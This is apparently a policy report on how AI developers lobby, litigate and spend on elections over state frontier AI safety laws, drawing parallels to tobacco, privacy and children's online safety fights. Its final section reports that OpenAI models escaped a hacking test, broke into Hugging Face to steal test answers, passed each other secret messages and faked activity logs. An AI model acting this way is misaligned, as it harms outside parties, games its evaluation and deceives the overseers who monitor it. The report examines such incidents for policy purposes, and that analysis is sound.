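The lessons about preemption hold up best because they depend on how courts read statutes, whatever the product. For decades, courts applied a few words in the 1969 law to cases its drafters had not discussed, and Congress took forty years to loosen those words. The members now writing a federal AI bill should expect companies to test every broad phrase in it. They should also make clear that the preemption clause does not cover general consumer law, which states used to recover most of the power they had lost.

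The graphic warning cases show how companies can use lawsuits to delay a rule. They can bring several weak or unrelated claims in turn, and the government has to defeat all of them before its rule takes effect. This works whatever the company's motives. An AI developer gains more from each year of delay than a cigarette maker did, because its product changes so fast that a rule may be out of date by the time the last case ends.

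The settlement is the part of the tobacco history that applies least to AI. Lawsuits by attorneys general may well change how OpenAI treats children or describes ChatGPT, because people have already been hurt and the states can demand the documents. But the tobacco agreement came 34 years after the surgeon general's report, and the states' bargaining power came from the number of people who had fallen ill in the meantime. A remedy that depends on many people having already been harmed would come too late for a risk that might arrive as a single disaster.

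## Lobbying and election spending in the states

Tobacco companies got rid of many city smoking rules by lobbying state legislatures. AI developers also try to shape state laws before anyone can challenge them in court. Since 2024 they have opposed, rewritten or endorsed successive versions of a similar frontier safety bill. In 2026 some developers' executives and investors also put tens of millions of dollars into elections. Their side lost the close general-election race on which they spent the most.

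### How a company influences a bill

A developer can testify at a hearing, propose amendments, ask the governor for a veto or write the first draft of a law itself. In December 2025 OpenAI filed a California ballot measure on chatbot safety. Transformer's *We're in the dumbest timeline* described the measure as designed to compete with a stricter proposal from Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group.

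Companies sometimes warn that a law will drive them out of the state. OpenAI did so in an August 2024 letter opposing SB 1047, California's first frontier safety bill. The bill's sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, replied that it covered every company doing business in California, wherever it had its headquarters, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site. To avoid the bill, a developer would have had to give up its Californian customers.

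The threat of a lawsuit is more credible, and it can change a bill's wording before anyone sues. New York's final RAISE Act covers only models developed, deployed or operated in the state. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* noted that this limit may help the law survive a legal challenge.

### What California dropped after the veto

SB 1047 passed the legislature in August 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers had to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, be able to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. They could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

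OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. OpenAI argued that Congress should regulate frontier safety, and Meta argued that the bill would discourage developers from publishing model weights. The AI Alliance, a group that IBM and Meta launched, favored a veto for a similar reason, saying it wanted to protect "open innovation." Elon Musk, whose company xAI later sued California over AB 2013, said the state should probably pass SB 1047.

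Anthropic at first said it would support the bill only if the legislature amended it. The company wanted California to drop a proposed new agency and to penalize developers mainly for causing harm, rather than for breaking detailed rules before any harm occurred. Legislators made some of these changes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs," although he was not certain.

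Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He said he vetoed it because it singled out expensive models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and ignored smaller models that might be just as dangerous. OpenAI had objected for a different reason. Newsom had also heard from opponents outside the companies, including members of Congress from California, so the veto does not show whose lobbying worked.

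Wiener's next bill, SB 53, kept a published safety plan, incident reports, whistleblower protection and a plan for a public computing cluster. It dropped the ban on unreasonably risky releases and the shutdown requirement. A version from the summer of 2025 would have required audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote. An expert group that Newsom convened after the veto had called independent risk assessment "essential," so the final law was weaker on this point than the governor's advisers recommended.

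OpenAI did not ask Governor Newsom to veto SB 53. In its August letter to him, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), the company asked the state to accept European or federal commitments as compliance and requested exemptions for startups. It also warned against a "California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) for AI innovation," referring to a law that critics blame for delaying construction. Anthropic endorsed the bill. According to Senator Wiener's office, so did the head of Elicit, a much smaller AI company.

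### How New York's bill shrank after it passed

The New York legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Anthropic took no official position, but co-founder Jack Clark said publicly that he worried the bill was too broad and could harm smaller companies. IAPP reported that Governor Kathy Hochul then waited until near her deadline to act on it.

In December Hochul proposed replacing the bill with the text of California's SB 53. eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing* reported that her first offer would have extended the deadline for incident reports from 72 hours to 15 days and cut the maximum fine to $1 million. The article also reported that industry groups that had held fundraisers for Hochul pushed hard for the changes.

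Legislators kept the 72-hour deadline. The fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million, and the fine for later violations fell from $30 million to $3 million, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Hochul also removed the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support for the law she signed, while asking for federal legislation.

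The amendment also changed who has to comply. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the original bill covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing, including more than $5 million on a single frontier model. The final law instead uses California's revenue threshold for its heaviest duties, so a startup that spends heavily on training but has few customers avoids those duties. The amendment also dropped coverage of models made by distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one.

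The bill as introduced also required independent audits. Accounts differ on when this requirement was dropped. MultiState places it in the introduced version, while NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) says the legislature passed it and negotiators removed it under heavy industry influence.

### Two bills in Illinois

In early 2026 Illinois legislators considered SB 3444, which would have protected frontier developers from liability for "critical harms," meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. The bill would have protected any developer that had published safety and transparency reports, even if its negligence had caused the harm, as long as it had not acted intentionally or recklessly.

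*Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports that OpenAI testified in support of this bill and that a company spokesperson praised its approach in April. Anthropic opposed it, saying transparency legislation should not provide a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability." Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, told Munis that the bill offered "near total protection" in exchange for a very weak requirement.

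OpenAI changed its position in May. The company's Caitlin Niedermeyer wrote to the state Senate, "We do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444," as quoted in Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*. Niedermeyer said OpenAI had backed the bill because it would help align state and national standards, and that some people had mistaken its silence on the liability provision for endorsement. That explanation is hard to accept, because PPC Land described the liability shield as the bill's central provision and the sponsor had called the bill "an initiative of OpenAI."

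By then OpenAI had endorsed the rival bill, which became SB 315. Anthropic had supported it earlier and told WIRED that it was the first AI lab to do so. SB 315 copied most of the California and New York laws and added yearly audits. Some amendments answered concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans, a safety group and the state's emergency agency, according to the local radio station Rewind 93.5. They clarified who could do the audits, what an audit should include and how to protect confidential information. Legislators also delayed the audits until 2028 and ruled out private lawsuits.

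Trade groups continued to oppose the bill. TechNet testified that audits would require private companies to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, Capitol News Illinois reported. That objection resembles the Ninth Circuit's reason for blocking California's climate-risk reports, so it also signaled a possible lawsuit. Chamber of Progress, whose partners include Google, Apple, Amazon and Andreessen Horowitz, sent a letter opposing the bill. The American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz also backs, declared its opposition too. Members don't necessarily agree with their trade group's position, but a company can use a trade group to oppose a popular bill without signing anything itself.

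The Illinois House passed SB 315 unanimously in May, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July. The law also bars local governments from regulating AI, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Developers want Congress to impose a similar ban on the states.

The table shows how the main provisions changed from bill to bill.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | RAISE Act as amended | SB 315 (2026) |
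|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on unreasonably risky releases | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes, before release | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2026 | No | Accounts differ | No | Yearly from 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of training computation; 30% for later violations | $1 million | $10 million; $30 million for later violations | $1 million; $3 million for later violations | $1 million; $3 million for later violations |

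Within two years of Newsom's veto of SB 1047, audit requirements had returned, but the bill's ban on releasing risky models had not. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million under SB 1047 to $1 million under SB 53.

Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* argued that opponents of regulation had hurt themselves by delaying a federal law, because each stricter state law increases what they must concede to get a deal in Congress. The federal bills of mid-2026 fit that argument, since they included audits.

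### OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofits

In August 2025, while SB 53 was before the legislature, a sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena from OpenAI to the home of Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a small nonprofit that supported the bill. Calvin said in October that OpenAI had demanded his private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. He accused the company of using its legal fight with Musk to intimidate critics.

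Musk had sued OpenAI over its plan to restructure as a more conventional business, and Encode had filed a brief supporting part of his case. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company wanted to know who was funding Encode and whether it was coordinating with Musk. Calvin said Musk had no role in funding Encode. Kwon also said that subpoenas are a normal part of litigation and that deputies often deliver them. He said OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 but had asked for it to match other rules.

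Transformer's *A deal not worth making* reported that OpenAI had also subpoenaed more nonprofits than people first realized. One was the Midas Project, a watchdog group whose founder, Tyler Johnston, objected that the demands were too broad. Joshua Achiam, who worked on OpenAI's mission, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great."

Kwon's explanation gives a better reason for the questions about money than for the demands for messages to legislators. OpenAI could argue that such messages might reveal Musk's involvement, but it could have asked about Musk directly. Courts do limit these demands. In *Perry v. Schwarzenegger* (2010), the Ninth Circuit protected a ballot campaign's internal strategy messages, although that reasoning may not apply to messages to legislators. A small nonprofit still has to pay a lawyer to object. Whatever OpenAI intended, the subpoenas made opposing the company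 more expensive while legislators were deciding on the bill.

### Who paid for the 2026 campaigns

Leading the Future, the largest AI political network, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. It wants light regulation and one national set of rules that overrides state laws. It works mainly through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave the network $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among the largest donors.

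A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Amodei gave it $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with the network, on the condition that the money not go to elections. The condition may have less effect than it appears to, because if Anthropic pays for the nonprofit's policy work, the nonprofit can spend more of its other donors' money on campaigns.

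The published totals measure different things:

| What the total covers | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Gifts from AI developers, executives and investors to super PACs and groups that hide their donors | More than $180 million | Campaign Legal Center |
| AI super PACs' spending on 68 House and Senate seats | $79 million | Stan, citing Tech Influence Watch |
| The two networks' spending in primaries | $50.7 million | Sledge, from federal filings |
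| The two networks' spending for or against Alex Bores | $21.3 million | Sledge, from federal filings |

The first figure comes from Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (September 2026). It measures donations to committees, which may not spend all the money they receive, so it is not an estimate of campaign spending.

Even disclosure filings don't always show where money goes. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes Sledge's analysis. A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

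Meta set up its own committees and concentrated on state races. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that the company planned to spend $65 million on state races. Totals for congressional races therefore exclude most of Meta's spending, and its final spending across the states is not known.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

Assemblymember Alex Bores sponsored the RAISE Act and then ran for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future named him its first target in November 2025. It announced its first ads against him in December, the same week Hochul's rewrite of his bill became public (Transformer). Bores warned that the attacks would deter other state legislators from regulating AI (Newsday, 2026).

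According to Stan, the network spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Those figures add up to slightly more than Sledge's total. Micah Lasher won the Democratic primary on June 23 with 39 percent of the vote to Bores's 35 percent (City & State, 2026).

The result is hard to attribute to Leading the Future. Lasher had the support of the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, and a super PAC with money from Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million for him, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. In a race this close, $8 million of attack ads could have changed the outcome, but the ads may also have helped Bores by making him nationally known and attracting money to his side.

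The network also gained little on policy. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and campaigned on AI safety, so New York's voters were choosing between two supporters of regulation. Adam Kovacevich, head of Chamber of Progress, told Fortune (2026) that it was too early to call either side's strategy a success or a failure.

### Wins, losses and influence

Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, largely on safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline."

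The overall results of the AI industry's election spending are hard to separate from those of the cryptocurrency industry, whose super PACs were the model for Leading the Future. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that candidates backed by crypto and AI committees lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by November 4. About two-thirds of the $250 million came from crypto, so this record is only a rough guide to how the AI committees did.

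Simple win rates are misleading because a committee can raise its own by giving small sums to candidates who are certain to win. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that the crypto network Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Money for a safe candidate may still buy goodwill, but the candidate's win doesn't show that voters shared the donor's goals.

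AI money also became a campaign issue. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races with Democratic ads about holding technology companies accountable, including one ad that attacked a North Carolina Republican for accepting support from an AI super PAC. Tech Oversight campaigns against large technology companies and has a reason to stress the backlash, but two leaders on the AI donors' side also had doubts. According to Stan's *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (2026), Brockman dropped plans to give Leading the Future another $25 million and called the subject "so much of a distraction." Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

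Election results cannot show how many legislators avoided AI bills for fear of being attacked as Bores was, and bills that are never introduced leave no record. Some evidence from Illinois points against a strong effect. The Illinois House passed SB 315 with no votes against it while Leading the Future was attacking Bores, and Pritzker signed the bill two weeks after Bores lost. The network's nonprofit arm also expressed support for SB 315, though only after it passed.

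The lobbying record supports somewhat firmer conclusions. In New York, industry groups asked for weaker terms, Governor Hochul proposed them, and some became law, so the lobbying probably had an influence. It's unclear how much the fundraisers mattered, because Hochul also had an independent reason to match California's law. In Illinois, the amendments on auditors addressed specific concerns that Anthropic and others had raised, which is better evidence of influence than a donation.

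### Why companies oppose or rewrite state bills

A company may seek an amendment to avoid the cost of a duty, to avoid conflicting rules, or to fix what it considers a badly designed law. Its public statements rarely settle which reason applies, because objecting to a "patchwork" of state laws sounds better than objecting to the expense. Its behavior after the legislature changes the bill is better evidence of its motive.

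| Motive | What the company would do | Closest example |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding cost | Oppose a duty even when the wording is clear and other states have the same one | OpenAI's support for a bill with a liability shield |
| Avoiding conflicting rules | Accept strict duties if every state adopts the same ones | OpenAI's request that California recognize the European code |
| Objecting to a bad law | Name a defect and drop its opposition once legislators fix it | Anthropic's change of position on SB 1047 |

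OpenAI's 2025 letter to Newsom is consistent with more than one motive. The European code contains real safety duties, so asking California to recognize it was a plausible way to avoid duplication. But OpenAI also asked California to accept any "safety-oriented agreement" with a relevant federal agency, without requiring that the agreement be as strict as state law, and this would have saved the company money as well as paperwork.

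OpenAI's and Anthropic's support for SB 315 is harder to explain as an attempt to limit costs or keep state laws consistent, because the audits are expensive and made Illinois's law different from California's and New York's. Both companies may think audits improve safety. They may also expect audits to burden less careful competitors, or to improve their own reputations at a price they can easily afford. They were probably not trying to keep out startups, because the law exempts companies with revenue below $500 million.

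TechNet's motive is easier to test. It objected that Illinois was requiring audits without national standards or certification for auditors. If a state creates those standards and TechNet still opposes the audits, cost is the more likely reason.

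## What the fights over privacy and children's online safety laws show

Several of the companies lobbying on AI had already spent years fighting state laws on personal data and on children's use of social media. They did well in the legislatures. Most states with a general privacy law started from a model that Amazon had helped write. In court, the trade association NetChoice at first stopped nearly every law it challenged, then began to lose on appeal.

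### How a weaker privacy law spread

In 2018 Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer, financed a California ballot measure on privacy. It would have let people sue companies for any violation, and it would have been hard for legislators to amend. Mactaggart agreed to withdraw it if the legislature passed an acceptable law by June 28, the deadline for changing the ballot. Legislators passed the California Consumer Privacy Act that day without a dissenting vote. The act gave people the right to see and delete the data companies held about them and to stop its sale, but they could sue only over certain data breaches. In 2020 voters approved a second Mactaggart measure, which strengthened the act and created a state privacy agency.

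Virginia passed a weaker law than California's in March 2021. It gives people similar rights, but only the attorney general can enforce them, and a company first gets 30 days to fix any violation. Virginia counts a transfer of data as a sale only if the recipient pays money for it, while California also counts trades for other benefits.

There is good evidence that companies have drafted state privacy bills. Reuters reported in November 2021 that Amazon had written Virginia's bill and had increased its political donations in the state tenfold over four years. The bill's framework came from a Washington State bill that Microsoft supported, which failed several times, largely over whether people could sue. The Markup, a news site, found in April 2021 that privacy bills in 14 states used the same framework as Virginia's or a weaker one.

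By the end of 2024, 19 states had general consumer privacy laws, or 20 counting Florida's, which mostly covers very large companies. California followed its own model and the other 18 used Virginia's, though some avoided its weaknesses. Maryland's 2024 law bans the sale of sensitive data, for example, and Colorado's lets the attorney general write detailed rules. Companies had supplied the model these states started from, and legislators who wanted stronger protections had to argue for each addition.

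Congress has twice considered replacing these laws with a federal one, offering a private right to sue in exchange. Both bills failed because too many people opposed either overriding state laws or allowing private lawsuits. In July 2022 a House committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act by 53 votes to 2. The bill would have overridden most state privacy laws and given people a limited right to sue, but it never reached the floor. Speaker Nancy Pelosi, a Californian, objected that it protected people less than California's law did, and Senator Maria Cantwell wanted stronger enforcement. In 2024 Cantwell and Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers, a Republican, proposed the American Privacy Rights Act. House Republican leaders opposed its private right to sue, and the committee canceled its vote that June.

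### What private lawsuits changed in Illinois

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 shows why companies so strongly resist laws that let people sue them. The act requires companies to get people's written consent before collecting scans of their faces or fingerprints, and lets people sue for $1,000 per negligent violation or $5,000 per reckless or intentional one. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), the Illinois Supreme Court held that plaintiffs need not prove any harm beyond the violation itself. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a class action over software that recognized faces in users' photos. In November 2021, it said it would shut the system down and delete the face data of more than a billion people, citing social concerns and uncertain regulation.

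Texas passed a similar law in 2009 but left enforcement to its attorney general, who first sued under it in 2022. Meta, Facebook's parent company, settled that case for $1.4 billion in 2024, more than twice what it had paid in Illinois. An attorney general can therefore win more than private plaintiffs, but the first case came 13 years after the law passed.

Private suits can also produce penalties out of proportion to the harm. In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court held that every scan of a worker's fingerprint was a separate violation. The restaurant chain estimated it could owe $17 billion. Illinois changed the law in 2024 to allow one recovery per person.

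### The claim that data rules restrict speech

Companies have a constitutional argument against privacy laws too, based on *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011). Pharmacies sold records of which doctors prescribed which drugs, and drug companies' sales representatives used them to tailor their pitches. Vermont barred pharmacies from selling the records for marketing, and drug companies from marketing with them, without the doctor's consent. The Supreme Court struck the law down, 6–3, because it disfavored drug companies' marketing and the people who delivered it. Researchers could still use the same records, and so could the state's own program promoting cheaper generics.

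The majority also wrote that "the creation and dissemination of information are speech." Lower courts have since used that line to protect some computer code, according to the Congressional Research Service's *First Amendment Challenges to Regulation of Social Media* (2026). If courts read the line broadly, any limit on selling a dataset, or on training a model with it, would be a limit on speech.

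The holding in *Sorrell* is narrower than that. The Court suggested that Vermont would have had a better case if it had protected the records generally, with few exceptions, as federal health privacy law does. In 2020, a federal judge in Maine declined to strike down a law requiring internet providers to get consent before using customers' data. *Sorrell* therefore most threatens laws with selective exceptions. A state law that let developers train models on medical records for research but not for advertising would be easy to compare to Vermont's.

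### NetChoice's record

NetChoice's members include Amazon, Google, Meta and X. It had nine full-time staff and $34 million in revenue in 2022, according to Pluribus News. Pluribus traces its lawsuits to a 2009 challenge to a youth privacy law in Maine, which the state later repealed. By 2024 NetChoice had filed ten recent suits, mostly over social media and children's safety, and had won temporary injunctions in nine, according to Clark's count for LexisNexis.

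NetChoice's list of its cases, on the same page as Foster's *NetChoice Sues New York* (2026), had grown to 27 by November 13, 2026. The list does not give outcomes. Sixteen of the cases concern laws that limit how minors use online services or how the services treat them. The rest concern matters such as warning labels, taxes and online marketplaces. The table sorts the sixteen by their latest known result.

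| Latest known result | Cases | States |
|---|---|---|
| Trial court blocked the law; no reversal known | 5 | Arkansas (two suits), Louisiana, Utah, Virginia |
| Injunction survives in part | 3 | California (two suits), Texas |
| Appeals court reversed or suspended the injunction | 4 | Florida, Georgia, Mississippi, Ohio |
| Trial court refused an injunction, at least in part | 2 | Nebraska, Tennessee |
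| No injunction ruling known | 2 | Maryland, South Carolina |

NetChoice had won at least a partial injunction in 12 of the 16 cases, but only five of those injunctions were known to be intact. Some of Clark's ten suits were not about children, so the two counts are not strictly comparable.

Trial judges continued to side with NetChoice. They permanently blocked Louisiana's law in December 2025, according to NetChoice (2025). In 2026 they blocked Virginia's one-hour daily limit for minors in February (Law360's *NetChoice v. Jason S. Miyares*) and a second Arkansas law in April (Law360's *NetChoice v. Griffin et al*). Most of NetChoice's losses came on appeal, but it had some success there too. The Fifth Circuit left the central requirement of a Texas law blocked in July 2026, according to NetChoice's *Litigation Center*, and in August the Sixth Circuit revived NetChoice's attempt to block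 Tennessee's law (MediaPost's *Tech Group Can Seek To Block Tennessee Social Media Law, Court Says* (2026)).

### Why the winning streak weakened

*Moody v. NetChoice* did the most damage to NetChoice's strategy. NetChoice had usually attacked whole laws by describing their effect on a few famous platforms, and after *Moody* that was no longer enough. In October 2026 the Eleventh Circuit reversed NetChoice's win against a Georgia law that requires parental consent before children under 16 open social media accounts. NetChoice had not supplied a full list of its own members that the law covered. The judges, whose earlier ruling the Supreme Court had thrown out in *Moody*, wrote that they had "learned the facial-challenge lesson the hard way," according to Reason's *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge* (2026).

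*Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025) also helped the states, by making age checks look less suspect. The Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that required pornography sites to check that visitors were adults. It applied intermediate scrutiny, although it had applied strict scrutiny to a similar federal law in 2004. The decision, as Vance (2026) summarizes it, covers only material that is obscene for minors, while most of what teenagers see on social media is protected speech.

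In June 2026 a divided Sixth Circuit upheld Ohio's parental consent law. The Congressional Research Service reports that the court considered the law subject to strict scrutiny, a harder test than the one Texas had faced in *Paxton*. In Masnick and Gellis's *Netchoice stories*, Masnick, a longtime critic of such laws, called the ruling a predictable consequence of *Paxton*, but the different test makes the connection looser than that. NetChoice nevertheless kept the law on hold while it prepared a petition to the Supreme Court. The law was due to take effect in January 2024, so NetChoice has already delayed it by almost three years.

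In August 2025, the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce its age-verification law despite a challenge from NetChoice. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the law was "likely unconstitutional" but agreed with the result because, in his view, NetChoice had not shown that the balance of harms favored it.

### The rulings on personalized feeds

The defeat most relevant to AI was over California's SB 976, a 2024 law that bars platforms from showing minors feeds based on their personal data and past behavior unless a parent consents. NetChoice challenged the law on behalf of its members, but in September 2025 the Ninth Circuit held that the association could not bring as-applied claims for them. Each platform had to take part in those claims because a court would have to examine how its feed worked.

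Meta, Google and TikTok then sued separately with evidence about their own systems. On August 5, 2026, Judge Edward Davila of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California denied all three an injunction. The companies said their feeds expressed a message, roughly that the user would find these posts interesting. Davila replied that the algorithm only predicted what would hold the user's attention, which made the feed "a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests." A feed full of cat videos, for example, doesn't mean that anyone at the company has judged cats to be good. He contrasted this with content moderation, in which people make moral judgments when they write rules against hate speech. SB 976 does not regulate those rules.

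The companies also argued that, as in *Sorrell*, they were using data about an audience to make a message more effective. Davila found the case different because Vermont's drug representatives already had a message, whereas a personalized feed can contain anything. Later that month he refused to suspend the law during the appeal, finding that complying would not cause irreparable harm (MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026)). In September the companies asked the Ninth Circuit to block the law, and no ruling on that request is known.

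Davila's reasoning would weaken xAI's claim that every choice in training a model is expression. The platforms had pointed out that employees chose what their algorithms should maximize, and he did not consider that choice expressive. xAI could answer that a chatbot writes sentences, while a feed only ranks other people's posts. Its written instructions to Grok also look more like moderation rules than like a prediction of what users want.

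### Which pattern AI policy resembles

Frontier safety laws have spread to three states much as the Virginia model did, with later states copying an earlier text, California's SB 53. SB 53 was also moderate. It left out the release ban in the vetoed SB 1047, and Anthropic endorsed it. But nobody has shown that a developer drafted SB 53, and the Illinois liability shield, which its sponsor did attribute to OpenAI, failed. Illinois then added audits to the California model. A better test of the parallel will be whether the next states copy the audits or leave them out.

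AI developers have done worse in court than NetChoice did at first. xAI has not persuaded any trial judge to block a state AI law, though it obtained an agreement in Colorado and a suspension on appeal in Minnesota. It began suing after *Moody*, when judges already expected detailed evidence.

A challenge to the frontier safety laws could be easier to prove because the laws cover few companies. NetChoice failed in Georgia partly because it could not say whom the law covered, but a challenger to SB 53 could name nearly every large frontier developer and compare their safety frameworks. Under the SB 976 ruling, however, if a claim depends on what one developer must disclose, that developer may have to sue under its own name instead of relying on a trade association.

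The frontier safety laws also lack a private right to sue, which removes one of the two disputes that defeated the federal privacy bills. Congress might therefore reach a deal on AI safety more easily. But without private lawsuits, enforcement depends on a few officials, and the Texas biometric law shows that officials can leave a law unused for years.

AI developers are also more divided than technology companies were over privacy laws, when most opposed private lawsuits. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed Illinois's SB 315, while TechNet opposed the bill's audit requirement. If a trade association sued over the audits, Illinois could defend the law by citing endorsements from two leading developers.

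## What these tactics do to frontier AI safety rules

No court has blocked any part of a frontier safety law. Opponents have weakened these laws mainly in the legislatures, by getting duties cut from bills before they passed. One consequence appeared in July 2026, when OpenAI models broke out of a test and hacked another company. California's emergency office said that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the incident.

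### The first year of SB 53

San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025) counted five companies that SB 53 would cover: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. OpenAI and xAI have frameworks, but no official count or grading of the frameworks is public. In one of the few outside assessments, Bullock called xAI's framework "barebones." Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state's privacy and consumer protection committee, said in August 2026 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53," Mission Local reported.

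That uncertainty arises because SB 53 provides no systematic way to verify compliance, as Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) pointed out. Enforcement depends on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

The first public accusation came from the Midas Project, a watchdog group. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's framework calls for extra safeguards at that level, meant to stop a model from deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety research. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the Midas Project's claim that OpenAI released the model without them. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, and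 that its tests had found no such ability. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous."

The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no penalty case under SB 53 had become public by early December. Before 2026, a developer that violated its own framework was only breaking a promise, so the law did make the dispute more serious. But if ambiguity turns out to be a good defense, developers will have a reason to write vague frameworks.

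Little is known about incidents either. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* links to a portal where developers and members of the public can report them confidentially. The state's first anonymized summary of these reports is due on January 1, 2027.

In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ziosi (2026) describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy. The law's first year has been disappointing by that standard, at least judging by what is public, though the state may have learned more from confidential filings.

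### Weaker drafting and the Hugging Face hack

While OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, they escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the test answers. About 700 AI agents joined the attack, according to Mission Local. OpenAI learned that its models were responsible only after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and called the FBI, according to a letter from fifteen attorneys general (Iowa Attorney General, 2026).

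Under SB 53, a developer must report a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the hack injured nobody. The law also requires a report when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, except during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior." OpenAI's agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. OpenAI had designed the test to bring out hacking, not concealment, so the deception clause arguably applied. The emergency office still concluded that the incident "did not meet the threshold."

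Earlier drafts of SB 53 were broader. The California State Assembly committee's analysis lists changes that legislators made "to address opposition concerns." One change limited some types of reportable incidents to those that cause actual harm. For example, the July 2025 draft required a report if someone stole or altered a model's weights in a way that could create safety risks. After a change on September 5, the bill required a report only if the theft or alteration resulted in death or injury.

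Nobody has publicly taken credit for that edit. State Senator Scott Wiener's spokesperson said the September changes came out of talks with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups and academics. Opponents clearly influenced the bill, but the record does not connect this clause to a particular company.

Wiener believes SB 1047, the bill Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the hack. But a reporting duty alone would not have stopped it, because OpenAI didn't know it was happening. Outside audits, which SB 1047 would have required from 2026, might have found the weak monitoring earlier. The audits cut from SB 53 would not have started until 2030, so their removal made no difference to this incident.

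In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The change would require developers to watch for models that bypass another company's security and expose its confidential information. The legislative session had only days left. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) puts the governor's deadline for signing bills at September 30, which has passed, and no such amendment is known.

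### What the public does not learn

No lawsuit has yet removed a safety document from public view, but negotiations over SB 53 kept some information private. An earlier version would have made developers publish risk assessments for models they use internally. The final law instead requires them to send summaries to the state's emergency office, and exempts those summaries from public records requests. The Hugging Face hack began with this kind of internal use.

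SB 53 also gives the state no express power to inspect what developers redact, whereas SB 1047 would have let the attorney general see unredacted safety plans. Employees can report some of this information, but the law's whistleblower clause covers only those responsible for managing critical safety risks and excludes contractors. Late amendments narrowed the clause, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025).

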